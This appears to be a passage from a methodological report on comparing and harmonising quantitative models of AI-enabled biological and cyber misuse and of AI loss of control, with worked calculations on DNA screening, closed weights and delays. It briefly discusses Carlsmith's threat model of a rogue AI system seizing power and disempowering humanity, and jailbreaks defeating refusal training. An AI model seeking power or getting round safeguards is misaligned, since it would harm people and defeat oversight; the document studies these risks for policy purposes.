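| Capability | Coaching through laboratory work and planning | The hardest benchmark task an AI system can solve | Advanced, planning and strategically aware |
| Attempt | About 2.6 a year without AI, 5.2 with it | Attackers × attempts per attacker | No count |
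| Success | Laboratory × operational × escalation | All the required tactics | Disempowerment of nearly all of humanity |
| Harm | Deaths | Dollars | Existential catastrophe or not |
| Safeguard | No separate slot, but can act through any parameter | None, since attackers have full access | No separate slot, but part of several premises |

Righetti's model fits quite well, but its entry in the attempt slot is ambiguous. The table assumes that his radicalisation rate applies to everyone in each group. If it applied only to people who would succeed in the laboratory and outside it, there would be roughly one attempt every 120 years without AI, and every attempt would lead to a release. The annual risk would be the same, but the police would have far fewer failed plots to discover. Righetti's comparisons with known terrorist plots favour the table's higher number of attempts.

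The schema has no slot for the target of an attack, but the target matters in SaferAI's model because large companies have more to lose than small ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines each scenario by its actor, target and method of attack, and recommends using established categories for all three so that others can replicate the work. Adding these slots would help with cyber attacks but leave blanks for other risks.

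A different weakness of SaferAI's capability slot is that once an AI system can solve a benchmark's hardest task, the risk model can't register any further improvement on that benchmark. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, one of SaferAI's two benchmarks, as an indicator because leading AI systems already solved about 93% of it.

Carlsmith's argument fits the schema worst. The AI system fills both the actor and the capability slots, and the attempt slot stays empty. Carlsmith also puts a trillion dollars of damage in the middle of the chain, whereas the schema records harm at the end. The death toll is better left blank than set to the world's population, because people might survive disempowerment.

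### One equation for cyber and biological misuse

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* goes further towards a shared schema than most published work. Anterola and colleagues compare AI companies' danger thresholds by applying their product of attempts, success and harm to both cyber and biological misuse. They add a multiplier for how widely a company releases its AI system.

For cyber attacks, they divide an estimated $500 billion of annual damage among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to sabotage on a national scale. For each type, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause and how often those would succeed. They calculate that public access to an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion of damage a year. Letting anyone download the system would double the added damage, while limiting access to vetted customers would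 cut it to about $0.3 billion. The division into types and the multipliers are their judgements.

An analyst can reproduce the $67.9 billion by hand, but only after reading an appendix. According to the appendix, the AI-assisted success rate covers only the extra attempts, many of which come from unskilled newcomers. The general equation subtracts the damage without AI from the damage with it, so an analyst who read only the equation could easily apply that rate to every attack. Doing so gives about $80 billion and implies that AI would nearly eliminate the most sophisticated attacks. Damage from previously unknown software flaws, for example, would fall from $25 billion to $1.3 billion. An analyst who skipped the reproduction test might carry the error into every later comparison.

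Recalculating the total also shows that about 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. The paper's proposed threshold, by contrast, is whether an AI system can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, but the equation would still yield $49.9 billion of added damage for a system that never did. Anterola and colleagues accept that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate.

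They also have two estimates of how often an attack on a company's network succeeds. The simulated attack gives 60%, while multiplying the chances of the separate steps gives 8.4%. They use the higher figure and leave the sevenfold difference unresolved. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

Cyber damage is measured in dollars and biological harm in casualties. The two can be compared using the thresholds in California's SB 53, which counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Comparing each type of harm with its own threshold avoids putting a dollar value on a life. But a government choosing between a cyber safeguard and a biological one would still need such a value, and treating the two thresholds as equal implies $20 million per death. The thresholds also apply to single incidents, whereas the $67.9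 billion cyber figure is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues therefore use the $1 billion threshold only as a rough reference point.

**Alternative routes.** Multiplying the probabilities of the stages of a biological attack understates the risk if attackers can complete a stage in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues use OR gates for two stages, acquisition and delivery. If attackers have three independent ways to complete acquisition, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%. A perfect safeguard against one of them would reduce this to 19%, but in a model with a single route, the same safeguard would stop every attack. DNA screening, for example, blocks only some routes. If the same lack of skill defeats an attacker on every route, however, the chance of completing acquisition is closer to 10%. Anterola and colleagues say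 that experts still disagree about whether these stages work like OR gates.

DNA screening also appears twice in the list of stages, as a barrier to acquisition and as something to evade at the end. An analyst who lowered the chance of success at both stages would count the safeguard twice. The cyber calculation has a similar problem. Stolen passwords can lead to ransomware, so adding the damage from each may count some of it twice.

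In the biological half of the paper, Anterola and colleagues don't estimate expected harm. They give no values for the number of attempts or the harm per attack. They found no test that covers a whole biological attack, is still hard enough for current AI systems, and is accepted by several companies. The shared equation therefore can't yet show whether cyber or biological misuse adds more risk.

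### Shared components

Risk models would be easier to compare if teams built them from the same parts. Jackson and colleagues suggest standard lists of attackers' steps, common risk factors, and sections of network that several teams could reuse. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of tactics that SaferAI used, is a good start for cyber attacks. If two teams use its categories, an analyst can compare their estimates tactic by tactic and find where they disagree.

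Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Anterola and colleagues based their six stages of a biological attack on OpenAI's list of five and on earlier work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Gryphon Scientific. Another team could reasonably divide the same attack differently. Loss of control would be even harder to standardise because researchers don't yet agree on what the term covers. Somebody would also have to update any shared list as attacks change.

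Shared labels can make different categories look equivalent. Anterola and colleagues adapted their five levels of attacker from a RAND classification of people who try to steal AI systems from their developers. They warn that their own levels, which describe people who use AI against others, aren't equivalent to RAND's.

Anterola and colleagues also took the step-by-step values for their network attack from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. SaferAI found that AI helps most with getting in and running malicious code, but in tests on the simulated network, the main obstacles were moving between computers and getting data out. The two scenarios use the same names for their steps, but the difficult steps are different. When Anterola and colleagues varied the values for those two obstacles over plausible ranges, the whole attack's chance of success ranged from about 5% to 12%.

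### When parameters are secret

Recoding requires numbers that the original authors may not want to publish, because a detailed model of a biological attack could show an attacker which step to work on.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed tiered disclosure, in which people see different amounts of detail depending on their security clearance or legal role. Software companies face a similar choice when they disclose a security flaw, because the details help both defenders and attackers. Participants also thought that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its parameter values, which tend to be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

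Recoding could follow the same division. The original modelers would publish the causal graph without the sensitive values. A trusted body would fill them in, run the reproduction test, and announce the recoded version's grade of equivalence. Outside researchers could then send that body safeguards to test and receive only the results.

Even the results can reveal secret values. Suppose a risk model multiplies its parameters and gives an annual risk of 1%. A researcher asks what the risk would be if laboratory work always succeeded, and the answer is 10%. She can divide 1% by 10% to learn that the secret chance of laboratory success is 10%. The trusted body would have to limit both the questions it accepts and the precision of its answers.

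Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The conflicting values for operational success in Righetti's report were found only because he had published the tables.

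## Making the models' assumptions comparable

Risk models recoded into the same form may still estimate different things. If an analyst wrote Righetti's formula and the expert survey as Bayesian networks, their results would still cover different attackers, death tolls and AI capabilities. Harmonisation gives the models the same scope, units, scenario or inputs, so that the remaining differences are easier to interpret.

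### What to align

The table lists eight things to check before comparing two results. Some mismatches can be fixed with arithmetic, others need new expert judgements, and a few can't be removed.

| | Arithmetic is enough if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Threat covered | the broader risk model reports the shared threat separately | experts must estimate the overlap; threats that don't overlap can't be aligned |
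| Actors | the risk model reports each group separately | experts must estimate each group's share; people and AI systems can't be aligned |
| Severity cut-off | the authors give the full range of death tolls | experts must estimate how many events would pass the new cut-off |
| Time period | the risk is the same every year | experts must estimate how the risk changes |
| Region | attackers are equally common and capable everywhere | experts must estimate the regional differences |
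| Capability scenario | both risk models use the same test result | experts must answer again under a shared scenario; a scenario with no counterpart can't be aligned |
| Safeguards in the baseline | the risk model has a parameter for each safeguard | experts must say which safeguards they assumed |
| Mean or median | the authors publish the full distribution or the individual answers | an analyst can only approximate one from the other |

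An analyst can easily match the actors in Righetti's risk model to those in another model, because he reports three groups separately. Leaving out biology PhDs lowers the formula's AI-assisted risk from 1.14% to 0.89% a year. An analyst can't make this adjustment to the survey, which collected only a single total.

Differences in the regions that models cover are hard to adjust for. Righetti first counted potential attackers in the United States, then multiplied the number of biology PhDs by 3.5 and the number of STEM graduates by 4 to cover the world. Dividing by the same factors recovers the number of American attackers but not the number of American deaths, because an epidemic that starts in one country can kill people in all of them.

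Safeguards are easy to count twice. Righetti's AI scenarios assume no new safeguards, but his operational success rate already accounts for the DNA screening that many suppliers do voluntarily. An analyst testing compulsory screening should subtract only the attacks that voluntary screening would have missed.

### From one year to many

Some risk models report the chance of a catastrophe in a year and others the chance by a certain date. If the annual chance is p, the chance of at least one event in n years is

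1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An annual risk of 1.0% becomes a cumulative risk of 9.6% over ten years. A cumulative risk P over n years corresponds to an annual risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Both formulas assume that the risk is the same every year, whatever happened in earlier years, which is a poor assumption for AI. If the annual risk started at 0.15% and rose in equal steps to 1.0% in the tenth year, the risk over the ten years would be 5.6%.

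An annual rate fits loss of control even worse. Spreading Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 gives about 0.11% a year. This implies as much risk in 2022 as in 2069, although he thought there was a 35% chance that the AI systems in question would still not be feasible and affordable by 2070. An annual figure would need a new judgement about when the risk arises.

The first formula can also overstate long-term risk when the annual rate is uncertain. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average rate is 1.0%, which gives a fifty-year risk of 39%. But the fifty-year risk is either 5% or 62%, which averages to 33%. It's better to calculate the cumulative risk in each run of a simulation and then average the results.

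### Means and medians

Righetti's results table presents his 2,000 expected deaths a year as a 0.15% annual chance multiplied by 2.5 million deaths, but that product is 3,750. The 2,000 is the median of his simulation results, which generally differs from the product of the inputs' central values.

The inputs here also seem to be different kinds of average. Righetti gives a 90% range for deaths of 100,000 to 10 million and lists the distribution as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. That distribution has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, a figure that appears in his instructions to reviewers for the same range. His 2.5 million is therefore probably close to a mean, and 3,750 is a median multiplied by a mean. Multiplying the two medians gives 1,500, which is closer to the 2,000 he reports.

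The medians for separate groups don't add up to the median for the groups combined either. Righetti puts the annual chance of an attack at 0.35% for biology PhDs, 0.1% for STEM graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but his figure for all three groups together is 1%. Rounding may explain some of the gap. The rest arises because each group's range extends much further above its median than below it, so in many simulation runs at least one group is far above its median.

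An analyst can estimate a missing mean if she assumes a lognormal distribution:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(top of the 90% range ÷ bottom) ÷ 3.29

For Righetti's annual chance of an epidemic, this gives a mean of about 0.35% without the AI capabilities and 2.6% with them, compared with medians of 0.15% and 1.05%. Multiplying the mean chance by the mean number of deaths gives roughly 9,000 expected deaths a year without AI, more than four times the published figure. These numbers are rough because the true means depend on the extreme ends of his distributions. Still, comparing one team's median with another team's mean could easily create the appearance of a fourfold disagreement where there is none.

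### Two epidemic estimates on one scale

The survey by Williams and colleagues puts the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with AI. Righetti's estimates seem lower (0.15%, rising to about 1.0%), as we'd expect, because they cover only lone attackers. Neither set of estimates is limited to one country. Both are annual, so we don't need to convert the time period if Righetti's risk stays the same until 2028, the year the survey covers.

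The difference in severity cut-offs can be reconciled with arithmetic alone. Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, while the survey counts those with more than 100,000. His 90% range for deaths starts at 100,000, so 95% of his simulated epidemics are above the survey's cut-off. Multiplying his estimates by 0.95 gives 0.14% and 1.0%.

This conversion relies on the lower end of his damage range, which hardly affects his estimate of expected deaths, so he had little reason to get it exactly right. If half of all epidemics that reached 10,000 deaths ended before reaching 100,000, the figures would be 0.08% and 0.5%.

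The next step is to use the same kind of average. An expert who thinks the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should answer 1.0% when asked for the chance of an epidemic in 2028. Each answer in the survey is therefore comparable to the mean of Righetti's distribution rather than its median. With the higher cut-off, his means are about 0.33% and 2.5%. The survey's figures are medians across experts, and converting them to means would require the individual answers.

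Making the models cover the same actors requires a new judgement about how much of the survey's risk comes from lone attackers. Righetti suggests that his baseline is lower than the survey's partly because the survey includes laboratory accidents. States and organised groups could also cause an epidemic. If lone attackers account for between a quarter and three-quarters of the survey's baseline risk, the baseline risk from them is 0.08% to 0.23%. With AI, that risk would be about 0.4% if they still accounted for a quarter of the total, and about 1.4% if they started at three-quarters and accounted for all the added risk.

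| Annual chance of an epidemic, without → with AI capabilities | Righetti | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| More than 100,000 deaths | 0.14% → 1.0% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| Mean of Righetti's distribution | 0.33% → 2.5% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| Lone attackers only | 0.33% → 2.5% | 0.08–0.23% → 0.4–1.4% |

After these conversions, Righetti's estimate is higher than the survey's. The AI-assisted figures differ by a factor of two to six, depending mainly on a share that nobody asked the experts to estimate. If the analyst keeps Righetti's medians, they are compatible with the upper end of the survey's range. The similarity of the published numbers is therefore weak evidence that Righetti and the experts agree.

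Finally, the two estimates assume different capability scenarios. Righetti's depends on a laboratory trial and a panel's scores for attack plans, while the survey's 1.5% depends on AI matching top virologists on a written test, and there is no formula for converting a test score into laboratory success.

The survey has a closer question, about AI enabling half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, for which the median answer was 1.25%. To apply this condition to Righetti's formula, we can assume that half of STEM graduates and biology PhDs succeed in the laboratory and keep the other AI-assisted values the same. The annual risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths is then about 3.4%, nearly three times the survey's figure, even though the formula covers only lone attackers.

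Much of this gap may come from how people interpret "half of non-experts". In a three-month trial, the organisers pay volunteers to keep going. Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three. If half of that 32% succeeded, laboratory success among STEM graduates would be 16%, and the total risk would fall to about 1.4%. His own AI scenario applies the trial result to attackers without this adjustment. Before concluding that he and the experts disagree about terrorism, an analyst should ask him and the experts whether the 50% refers to volunteers or attackers.

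The comparison also depends on which survey answer is used. Righetti compares his AI scenario with an answer of about 2%, higher than the 1.5% that Williams and colleagues highlight. For his scenario in which AI also helps to discover viruses, he writes in the main text that the survey gave similar results, but in the appendix that it had no equivalent question. Aligning that scenario with the survey would require asking the experts again.

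The conditions can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, which most participants didn't expect until after 2030. The 0.3% is therefore no longer a forecast for a world without that capability, or for the present one. We also can't assume that the experts would now say 1.5%, because some may have decided that the test was easier than they had thought.

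### Authors' inputs and common inputs

The three invented teams modelling attacks on a power grid illustrate how the amount of harmonisation affects what readers can learn from comparing models. If the teams harmonised nothing, team A might report 300 expected deaths a year and team B a 71% chance of at least one successful attack, and a reader couldn't tell whether the two teams disagreed.

Under partial harmonisation, every team answers the same question but keeps its own parameter values. All three teams now report expected deaths. B's and C's results look almost the same, but they differ from A's for different reasons.

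Full harmonisation also gives the models the same parameter values. Suppose the organisers set the chance that an intruder reaches the grid's controls at 30%, halfway between model A's 20% and model B's 40%.

| Expected deaths a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' inputs | 300 | 600 | 660 |
| Common inputs | 450 | 450 | 990 |

The difference between A and B disappears, so it came entirely from that parameter. C is still 2.2 times as high as A, because only C includes a second way in. The organisers could now commission a test of the controls to settle the first disagreement, and an inspection of the unpatched software to settle the second.

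Teams should therefore run their risk models twice, once with their own inputs and once with common inputs. The first run shows how much risk each team believes there is, and the second helps explain why their estimates differ. A policymaker who saw only the first run might wrongly conclude that B and C had similar reasons for their estimates, and one who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that A and B agreed about the risk.

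The main objection to common inputs is that they can erase important disagreements. No team believes the 30%, and if B's 40% came from a real test of the grid, the common run would replace evidence with a compromise. In models of AI misuse, this danger is greatest for the number of people who attempt attacks, because estimates differ enormously and an organiser may be tempted to just pick one.

Righetti's formula shows how much the choice could matter. He summarises the survey's answers for biology PhDs as 1 to 100 attempts per million people a year, compared with his own 0.3. The survey's median answers also imply that about 11% of these attempts would succeed in the laboratory. Using these values in his formula, and keeping his other values, gives a 0.2% to 20% annual chance that PhDs cause an epidemic. Yet the median expert in the same survey put the risk from all human causes at 0.3%.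 An organiser who imposed the higher attempt rates would attribute to the experts a total risk that most of them would reject.

Using common inputs can also cause errors when two teams use the same name for different quantities. The median expert thought that 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the DNA for the 1918 influenza virus if screening weren't compulsory. Righetti's 26% estimate for operational success applies only to those who have already succeeded in the laboratory, whom he expects to be more capable than most. Replacing his 26% with 10% would cut the estimated AI-assisted risk from STEM graduates from 0.69% to 0.26%, but only by mixing up these two groups.

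It makes sense for the teams to share inputs they have no particular reason to dispute, such as the number of people with biology doctorates. If they have reason to dispute an input, running the models with a common value is still useful for diagnosis, but the organisers shouldn't present the results as anyone's estimate of the risk.

### The US social cost of carbon

Before 2009, US federal agencies put different values on the damage from carbon dioxide or ignored it. An interagency working group then ran three climate-economy models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) with common inputs to produce shared estimates of the social cost of carbon for use in government decisions.

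The group gave all three models the same scenarios for population, income and emissions, the same distribution for climate sensitivity, and the same discount rates, which determine how much future damage counts today. It left most other assumptions, including how much damage warming causes, as the developers had set them. The group then combined the results into four values for agencies to use. This made regulations more consistent, since two agencies would no longer value the same cut in emissions differently.

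However, the same input didn't always have the same effect across models. The National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016) found that raising climate sensitivity in DICE also changes how fast temperatures adjust. PAGE has no such offsetting change, so it responds more strongly to the same new value.

A common scenario can also affect a result in more than one way. The National Academies describe a calculation in which population and income help determine both emissions and the damage from warming, so changing them doesn't isolate either part. The same would happen in an AI risk model where laboratory success affects both how many people try and how many succeed.

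Another criticism was that the group left some unhelpful differences between the models in place. The National Academies found that many differences between the three models' climate components came from parameter choices, including parameters set to zero. DICE, for example, left out all feedback between the climate and the carbon cycle. All three components could be treated as special cases of one simple climate model, FAIR. Researchers usually use several models because experts disagree about how the world works, so keeping these components separate made scientific disagreement look larger than it was.

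The group had combined results across models, scenarios, uncertain parameters, regions and types of damage to produce the official central value of $37 a tonne. *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon*, a technical assessment, examined what that value represented. It found large differences between the models in structure, behaviour and results, which an agency could not see from the $37 alone.

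Critics also objected that the models' damage estimates were out of date. Common inputs couldn't fix this because the group had deliberately left damages to the developers. The climate components probably needed more harmonisation, but differences over damages needed to stay visible so that people could examine them.

One approach was to compare the models one component at a time. *Understanding the Social Cost of Carbon: A Model Diagnostic and Inter-Comparison Study* ran controlled experiments on DICE, FUND and PAGE and compared the results of individual components as well as the final costs. The National Academies also proposed testing the models' simple climate components against fuller climate models.

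AI risk modellers have no fuller model to test against, but they could copy the controlled experiments. Each team would report the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success under both sets of inputs. For Righetti and the survey's experts, this could show whether the gap between 3.4% and 1.25% comes from different estimates of how many people would try, how many would succeed, or how many releases would become epidemics.

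## Running the same interventions through every model

Once several models estimate the same risk, an analyst can make the same change to each and see how far its estimate falls. The policymaker choosing between DNA screening and jailbreak protection needs this comparison, but researchers have measured few of the effect sizes it requires.

### Specifying an intervention

"Mandatory DNA screening" is too vague to enter into a risk model. A usable description has to cover what changes, for whom, when, how completely, and how attackers respond. An invented example:

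- companies that sell synthetic DNA must check their customers and orders, and refuse suspicious ones
- the rule covers every supplier in the G20 countries
- it takes effect in January 2028
- it stops half of the attackers without doctorates and a fifth of those with doctorates in biology
- two in five of the attackers it stops find a supplier elsewhere and then do as well as before.

The last line reduces the effect on attackers without doctorates from 50% to 30%. If all the stopped attackers turned to explosives instead, the risk of an epidemic would fall by the full 50%, but some of the harm would move to a threat that the risk model doesn't cover. This is a realistic worry, because Righetti suggests that easier methods of attack are one reason few people would persist with biological weapons. Teams should therefore run each intervention twice, with and without a response from attackers.

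Company safeguards need even more detail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by an industry body for AI developers, separates measures by where they act. Developers can change the AI model, for example by removing dangerous biology from its training data or training it to refuse harmful requests. They can add filters to the system around it. Other measures, such as DNA screening, work outside the AI system.

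A jailbreak that defeats refusal training may achieve little if the AI model never learned the dangerous biology. Refusal training may also be less robust when anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), since users can then retrain the model. A specification should therefore state which measures it includes and whether the weights are closed.

It should also say how long the effect lasts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete if other developers release equally capable systems without them. An analyst who assumes that a safeguard stops 80% of attackers indefinitely also assumes that this won't happen.

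### Setting a safeguard and observing one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, distinguished between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. The risk of an epidemic given that we observe screening, P(epidemic | screening) in his notation, can be very different from the risk if someone imposes screening, P(epidemic | do(screening)).

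Suppose half of all years are tense, with many people plotting attacks, and half are calm. Governments are more likely to require screening in tense years.

| | Tense years | Calm years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that screening is compulsory | 80% | 20% |
| Annual risk without screening | 2% | 0.2% |
| Annual risk with screening | 1% | 0.1% |

Screening halves the risk in both kinds of year. But years with screening are mostly tense, so their average risk is 0.82%, compared with 0.56% in years without it. Someone who compared only these averages might conclude that screening makes epidemics more likely. If a government imposed screening every year, the average risk would be 0.55%, against 1.1% if it never did.

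To set a variable in a Bayesian network, an analyst deletes the arrows leading into it and fixes its value. The value then provides no evidence about the variable's usual causes. If she leaves the arrows in place, the network treats the safeguard as evidence about its causes, which here would raise the probability that the year is tense.

Righetti's formula avoids this problem because nothing in it determines whether screening exists, so changing a parameter always amounts to setting it. The survey is more ambiguous because Williams and colleagues asked experts how their forecasts would change with safeguards in place. One expert might imagine governments that take biosecurity seriously and have also improved disease surveillance, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Another might imagine a law rushed through after an attack, which would make them look less effective.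 Williams and colleagues could have asked experts to suppose that the law passed for reasons unrelated to the level of risk.

### The survey's results for safeguards

In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, company safeguards and mandatory DNA screening together cut the median expert's estimate of annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. This 68% reduction removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two measures also brought the risk close to baseline when AI enabled only 10% of non-experts to make the virus.

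The company measure required developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the weights closed and to protect the systems against jailbreaks. A policy that strengthened jailbreak protection but still allowed companies to release their weights would be weaker than the one the experts considered. The screening requirement applied in major economies.

The combined figure is also little help in choosing between the measures. If the two are equally effective and fail independently, each would cut the risk by 43% on its own. If the same skilled attackers get past both, each might cut it by 68% on its own, and adding the other would achieve nothing. One measure might also account for the entire reduction. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail for different reasons, but we can't tell from the 0.4% whether the experts thought these two do.

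### Finding a place for each intervention

The table shows where four interventions would enter five of the published risk models.

| | Righetti | Expert survey | SaferAI | Berkeley network | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Operational success | Combined with company safeguards | Not represented | Not represented | Not represented |
| Closed weights with misuse safeguards | Laboratory success and radicalisation | Combined with screening | New parameter for attackers without access | Nodes for attackers' abilities | Not represented |
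| Stronger cyber defence | Not represented | Not represented | Success rate of each tactic | Nodes for defences | Not represented |
| One-year delay in deployment | Values without AI for one more year | Needs a new question | Lower benchmark score for one more year | Nodes for AI capability | Needs new judgements |

"Not represented" doesn't mean that the intervention has no effect. If screening cuts the risk by 40% in Righetti's formula and an analyst enters a zero for SaferAI, the average reduction is 20%, even though SaferAI never considered biological attacks. Zeros can also create false agreement. Cyber defence would rank last in two biological risk models, although neither includes a cyber attack.

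A zero is correct when a risk model includes the relevant step and the intervention doesn't change the result. For example, company safeguards have no effect in Righetti's baseline because the attackers in it get no help from AI that safeguards could block.

Carlsmith's premises are so broad that an analyst could fit almost any intervention into them. She could argue that screening or better cyber defence would give a rogue AI system fewer ways to seize power, and on that basis lower his estimate for disempowerment from 40% to 38%. But that change would be her own guess, so the result should be attributed to both of them.

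Most of the risk models can represent a delay, but its measured effect depends on the period considered. Suppose Righetti's AI-assisted risk of 1.0% a year would begin immediately without a delay, and a delay keeps it at 0.15% for one year. The delay cuts that year's risk by 85% but doesn't change the risk in later years. Over ten years, it lowers the cumulative risk from 9.6% to 8.8%, a reduction of about 8%. Two teams that agree on every input could therefore report reductions of 85% and 8% because they measured over different periods.

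This calculation also assumes that nobody uses the extra year to reduce the risk. If companies used it to improve their safeguards, or governments used it to introduce DNA screening, the benefit would last longer. In Carlsmith's argument, most of the benefit would come from such work, because one year makes little difference to whether companies can build dangerous AI systems by 2070 but might give researchers time to make them safer. The specification should include what people do with the extra year.

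### Why product models agree automatically

Many AI risk models multiply a series of factors, such as attempts, success and harm. Call the factors x₁ to xₙ, so that the risk is

R = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If an intervention cuts the first factor by a share e, the new risk is

(1 − e)x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ = (1 − e)R

The risk therefore falls by the same share e, whatever the values of the factors. It also doesn't matter which factor the intervention cuts, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. This is why phishing training halved the risk for both teams in the grid example, although team B's total was twice team A's.

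Suppose the organisers of a comparison tell every team that screening halves one factor and that jailbreak protection cuts another by 30%. Every team with a product model will then rank screening above jailbreak protection, even if one team estimates ten deaths a year and another a million. The organisers' choice of effect sizes determines this ranking, so the teams' agreement is no evidence that screening is better.

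Running a Monte Carlo simulation doesn't change this if the effect size is fixed, since every simulated result shrinks by the same share. Reporting the chance of at least one attack changes the size of the effect but not the ranking. For example, halving the success rate of attacks on the invented grid cuts the chance of a successful attack in a year from 46% to 26%, a reduction of slightly less than half.

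A shared ranking is more informative when the risk models could have disagreed. Each CISNET model, for example, calculated the benefit of a mammography schedule from its own account of how tumours grow. AI risk modellers could similarly let each team estimate how much screening lowers the chance of success. The organisers would then have to publish those estimates, because in a product model the estimates alone determine the ranking.

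### When attackers differ

Righetti calculates a product for each of three groups of attackers, then adds the products to get the total risk. Rankings can change in a sum because a safeguard may affect some groups more than others.

Righetti's summary tables mislabel operational success as the share of people who are stopped, which matters to an analyst using the formula to test screening. Taking the label literally would give an AI-assisted risk of 2.7% a year instead of the 1.05% he reports. It would also imply that about 3.1 million people could carry out an attack, instead of the 981,000 he reports.

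The mistake would be worse in a test of screening. An analyst who believed the label would raise the parameter, perhaps from 26% to 52%, to represent better screening. In the actual formula, this doubles the risk from people without doctorates, so better screening would appear to increase the risk of terrorism.

With the parameter read correctly, the effect of an intervention on the total is each group's share of the risk times the reduction for that group, added up. Biology PhDs account for 74% of the risk without the AI capabilities but only 21% with them. The table applies three interventions with invented effects:

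- staff vetting at biology laboratories, which stops half of PhDs and nobody else
- DNA screening, which stops a fifth of PhDs and half of everyone else
- company safeguards, which deny AI help to 80% of attackers in every group and return them to their chances without AI.

| Reduction in annual risk | Without the AI capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | 37% | 11% |
| DNA screening | 28% | 44% |
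| Company safeguards | 0% | 69% |

The smaller effect of screening on PhDs follows Righetti's view that they can more easily make their orders look legitimate. Vetting is better than screening if AI doesn't help attackers and much worse if it does, even though each intervention's effect on each group is the same in both columns. Two teams that used this formula but disagreed about how much AI helps novices could therefore rank the interventions differently.

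The policymaker mainly needs to compare screening with company safeguards. With these effects, company safeguards are better than screening if they deny AI help to more than about 51% of attackers. This break-even point depends heavily on how well screening works, and there is a little evidence on that. Righetti summarises the survey's answers on whether STEM graduates could obtain the DNA for the 1918 influenza virus as 1% to 10%. The 10% is the median expert's answer if screening isn't mandatory, and the 1% is presumably the answer if it is.

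If so, the experts think mandatory screening would stop 90% of the graduates who could otherwise get the DNA. If it stopped the same share of everyone without a doctorate and had no effect on PhDs, it would cut the AI-assisted risk by 71%, and company safeguards would have to deny help to 83% of attackers to match it. But 90% may be too high, because the survey asked about graduates in general, and those capable of the laboratory work would probably be better at getting past screening.

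The survey's combined result fits either assumption about screening. If screening stops half of attackers without doctorates and a fifth of those with them, Righetti's formula gives the survey's 68% reduction when company safeguards deny help to about 53% of attackers. Each measure alone would then cut the risk by roughly 45%, so neither would be clearly better. If screening stops 90% of attackers without doctorates, it would cut the risk by more than 68% on its own. The survey and the formula cover different attackers, so this comparison is only approximate, but it shows that the combined figure reveals little about how much each measure contributes.

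### Three invented risk models and four interventions

A hypothetical example shows how to measure agreement between models and what to do when it is weak. Teams P, Q and R all estimate expected annual deaths from AI-assisted attacks, but they disagree about where the danger comes from.

| Expected deaths a year | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics caused by novices | 3,500 | 200 | 200 |
| Epidemics caused by skilled attackers | 1,000 | 700 | 200 |
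| Cyber attacks | 500 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

All three teams use the same effect sizes. DNA screening prevents 50% of the deaths from novices' epidemics and 20% of those from skilled attackers' epidemics. Closed weights with misuse safeguards prevent 60% of the deaths from novices' epidemics, 10% of those from skilled attackers' epidemics, and 30% of those from cyber attacks. Stronger cyber defence prevents 50% of the deaths from cyber attacks. Delaying deployment prevents 15% of deaths of every kind.

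| Deaths averted a year (rank) | P | Q | R | Sum of ranks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 1,950 (2) | 240 (1) | 140 (4) | 7 | 660 |
| Closed weights with safeguards | 2,350 (1) | 220 (2) | 620 (2) | 5 | 180 |
| Stronger cyber defence | 250 (4) | 50 (4) | 800 (1) | 9 | 2,100 |
| Delay | 750 (3) | 150 (3) | 300 (3) | 9 | 1,600 |

Kendall's W, a measure of rank agreement named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, is 1 if every risk model gives the same ranking and 0 if the sums of the ranks are all equal. For m risk models and n interventions,

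W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

where S measures how far the sums of ranks are spread out. To calculate S, subtract the average sum from each sum, square the differences and add them up. The average here is 7.5, so S is 0.25 + 6.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 11. With three risk models and four interventions, W is 132 ÷ 540, or 0.24, which is weak agreement. For P and Q alone it is 0.9.

W treats every change of order alike, however small the difference between the interventions. P and Q rank screening and company safeguards in opposite orders, but in Q the two differ by only 20 deaths a year. W also depends on which interventions the organisers chose. Without cyber defence, which caused most of the disagreement, W for all three teams would have been 0.44.

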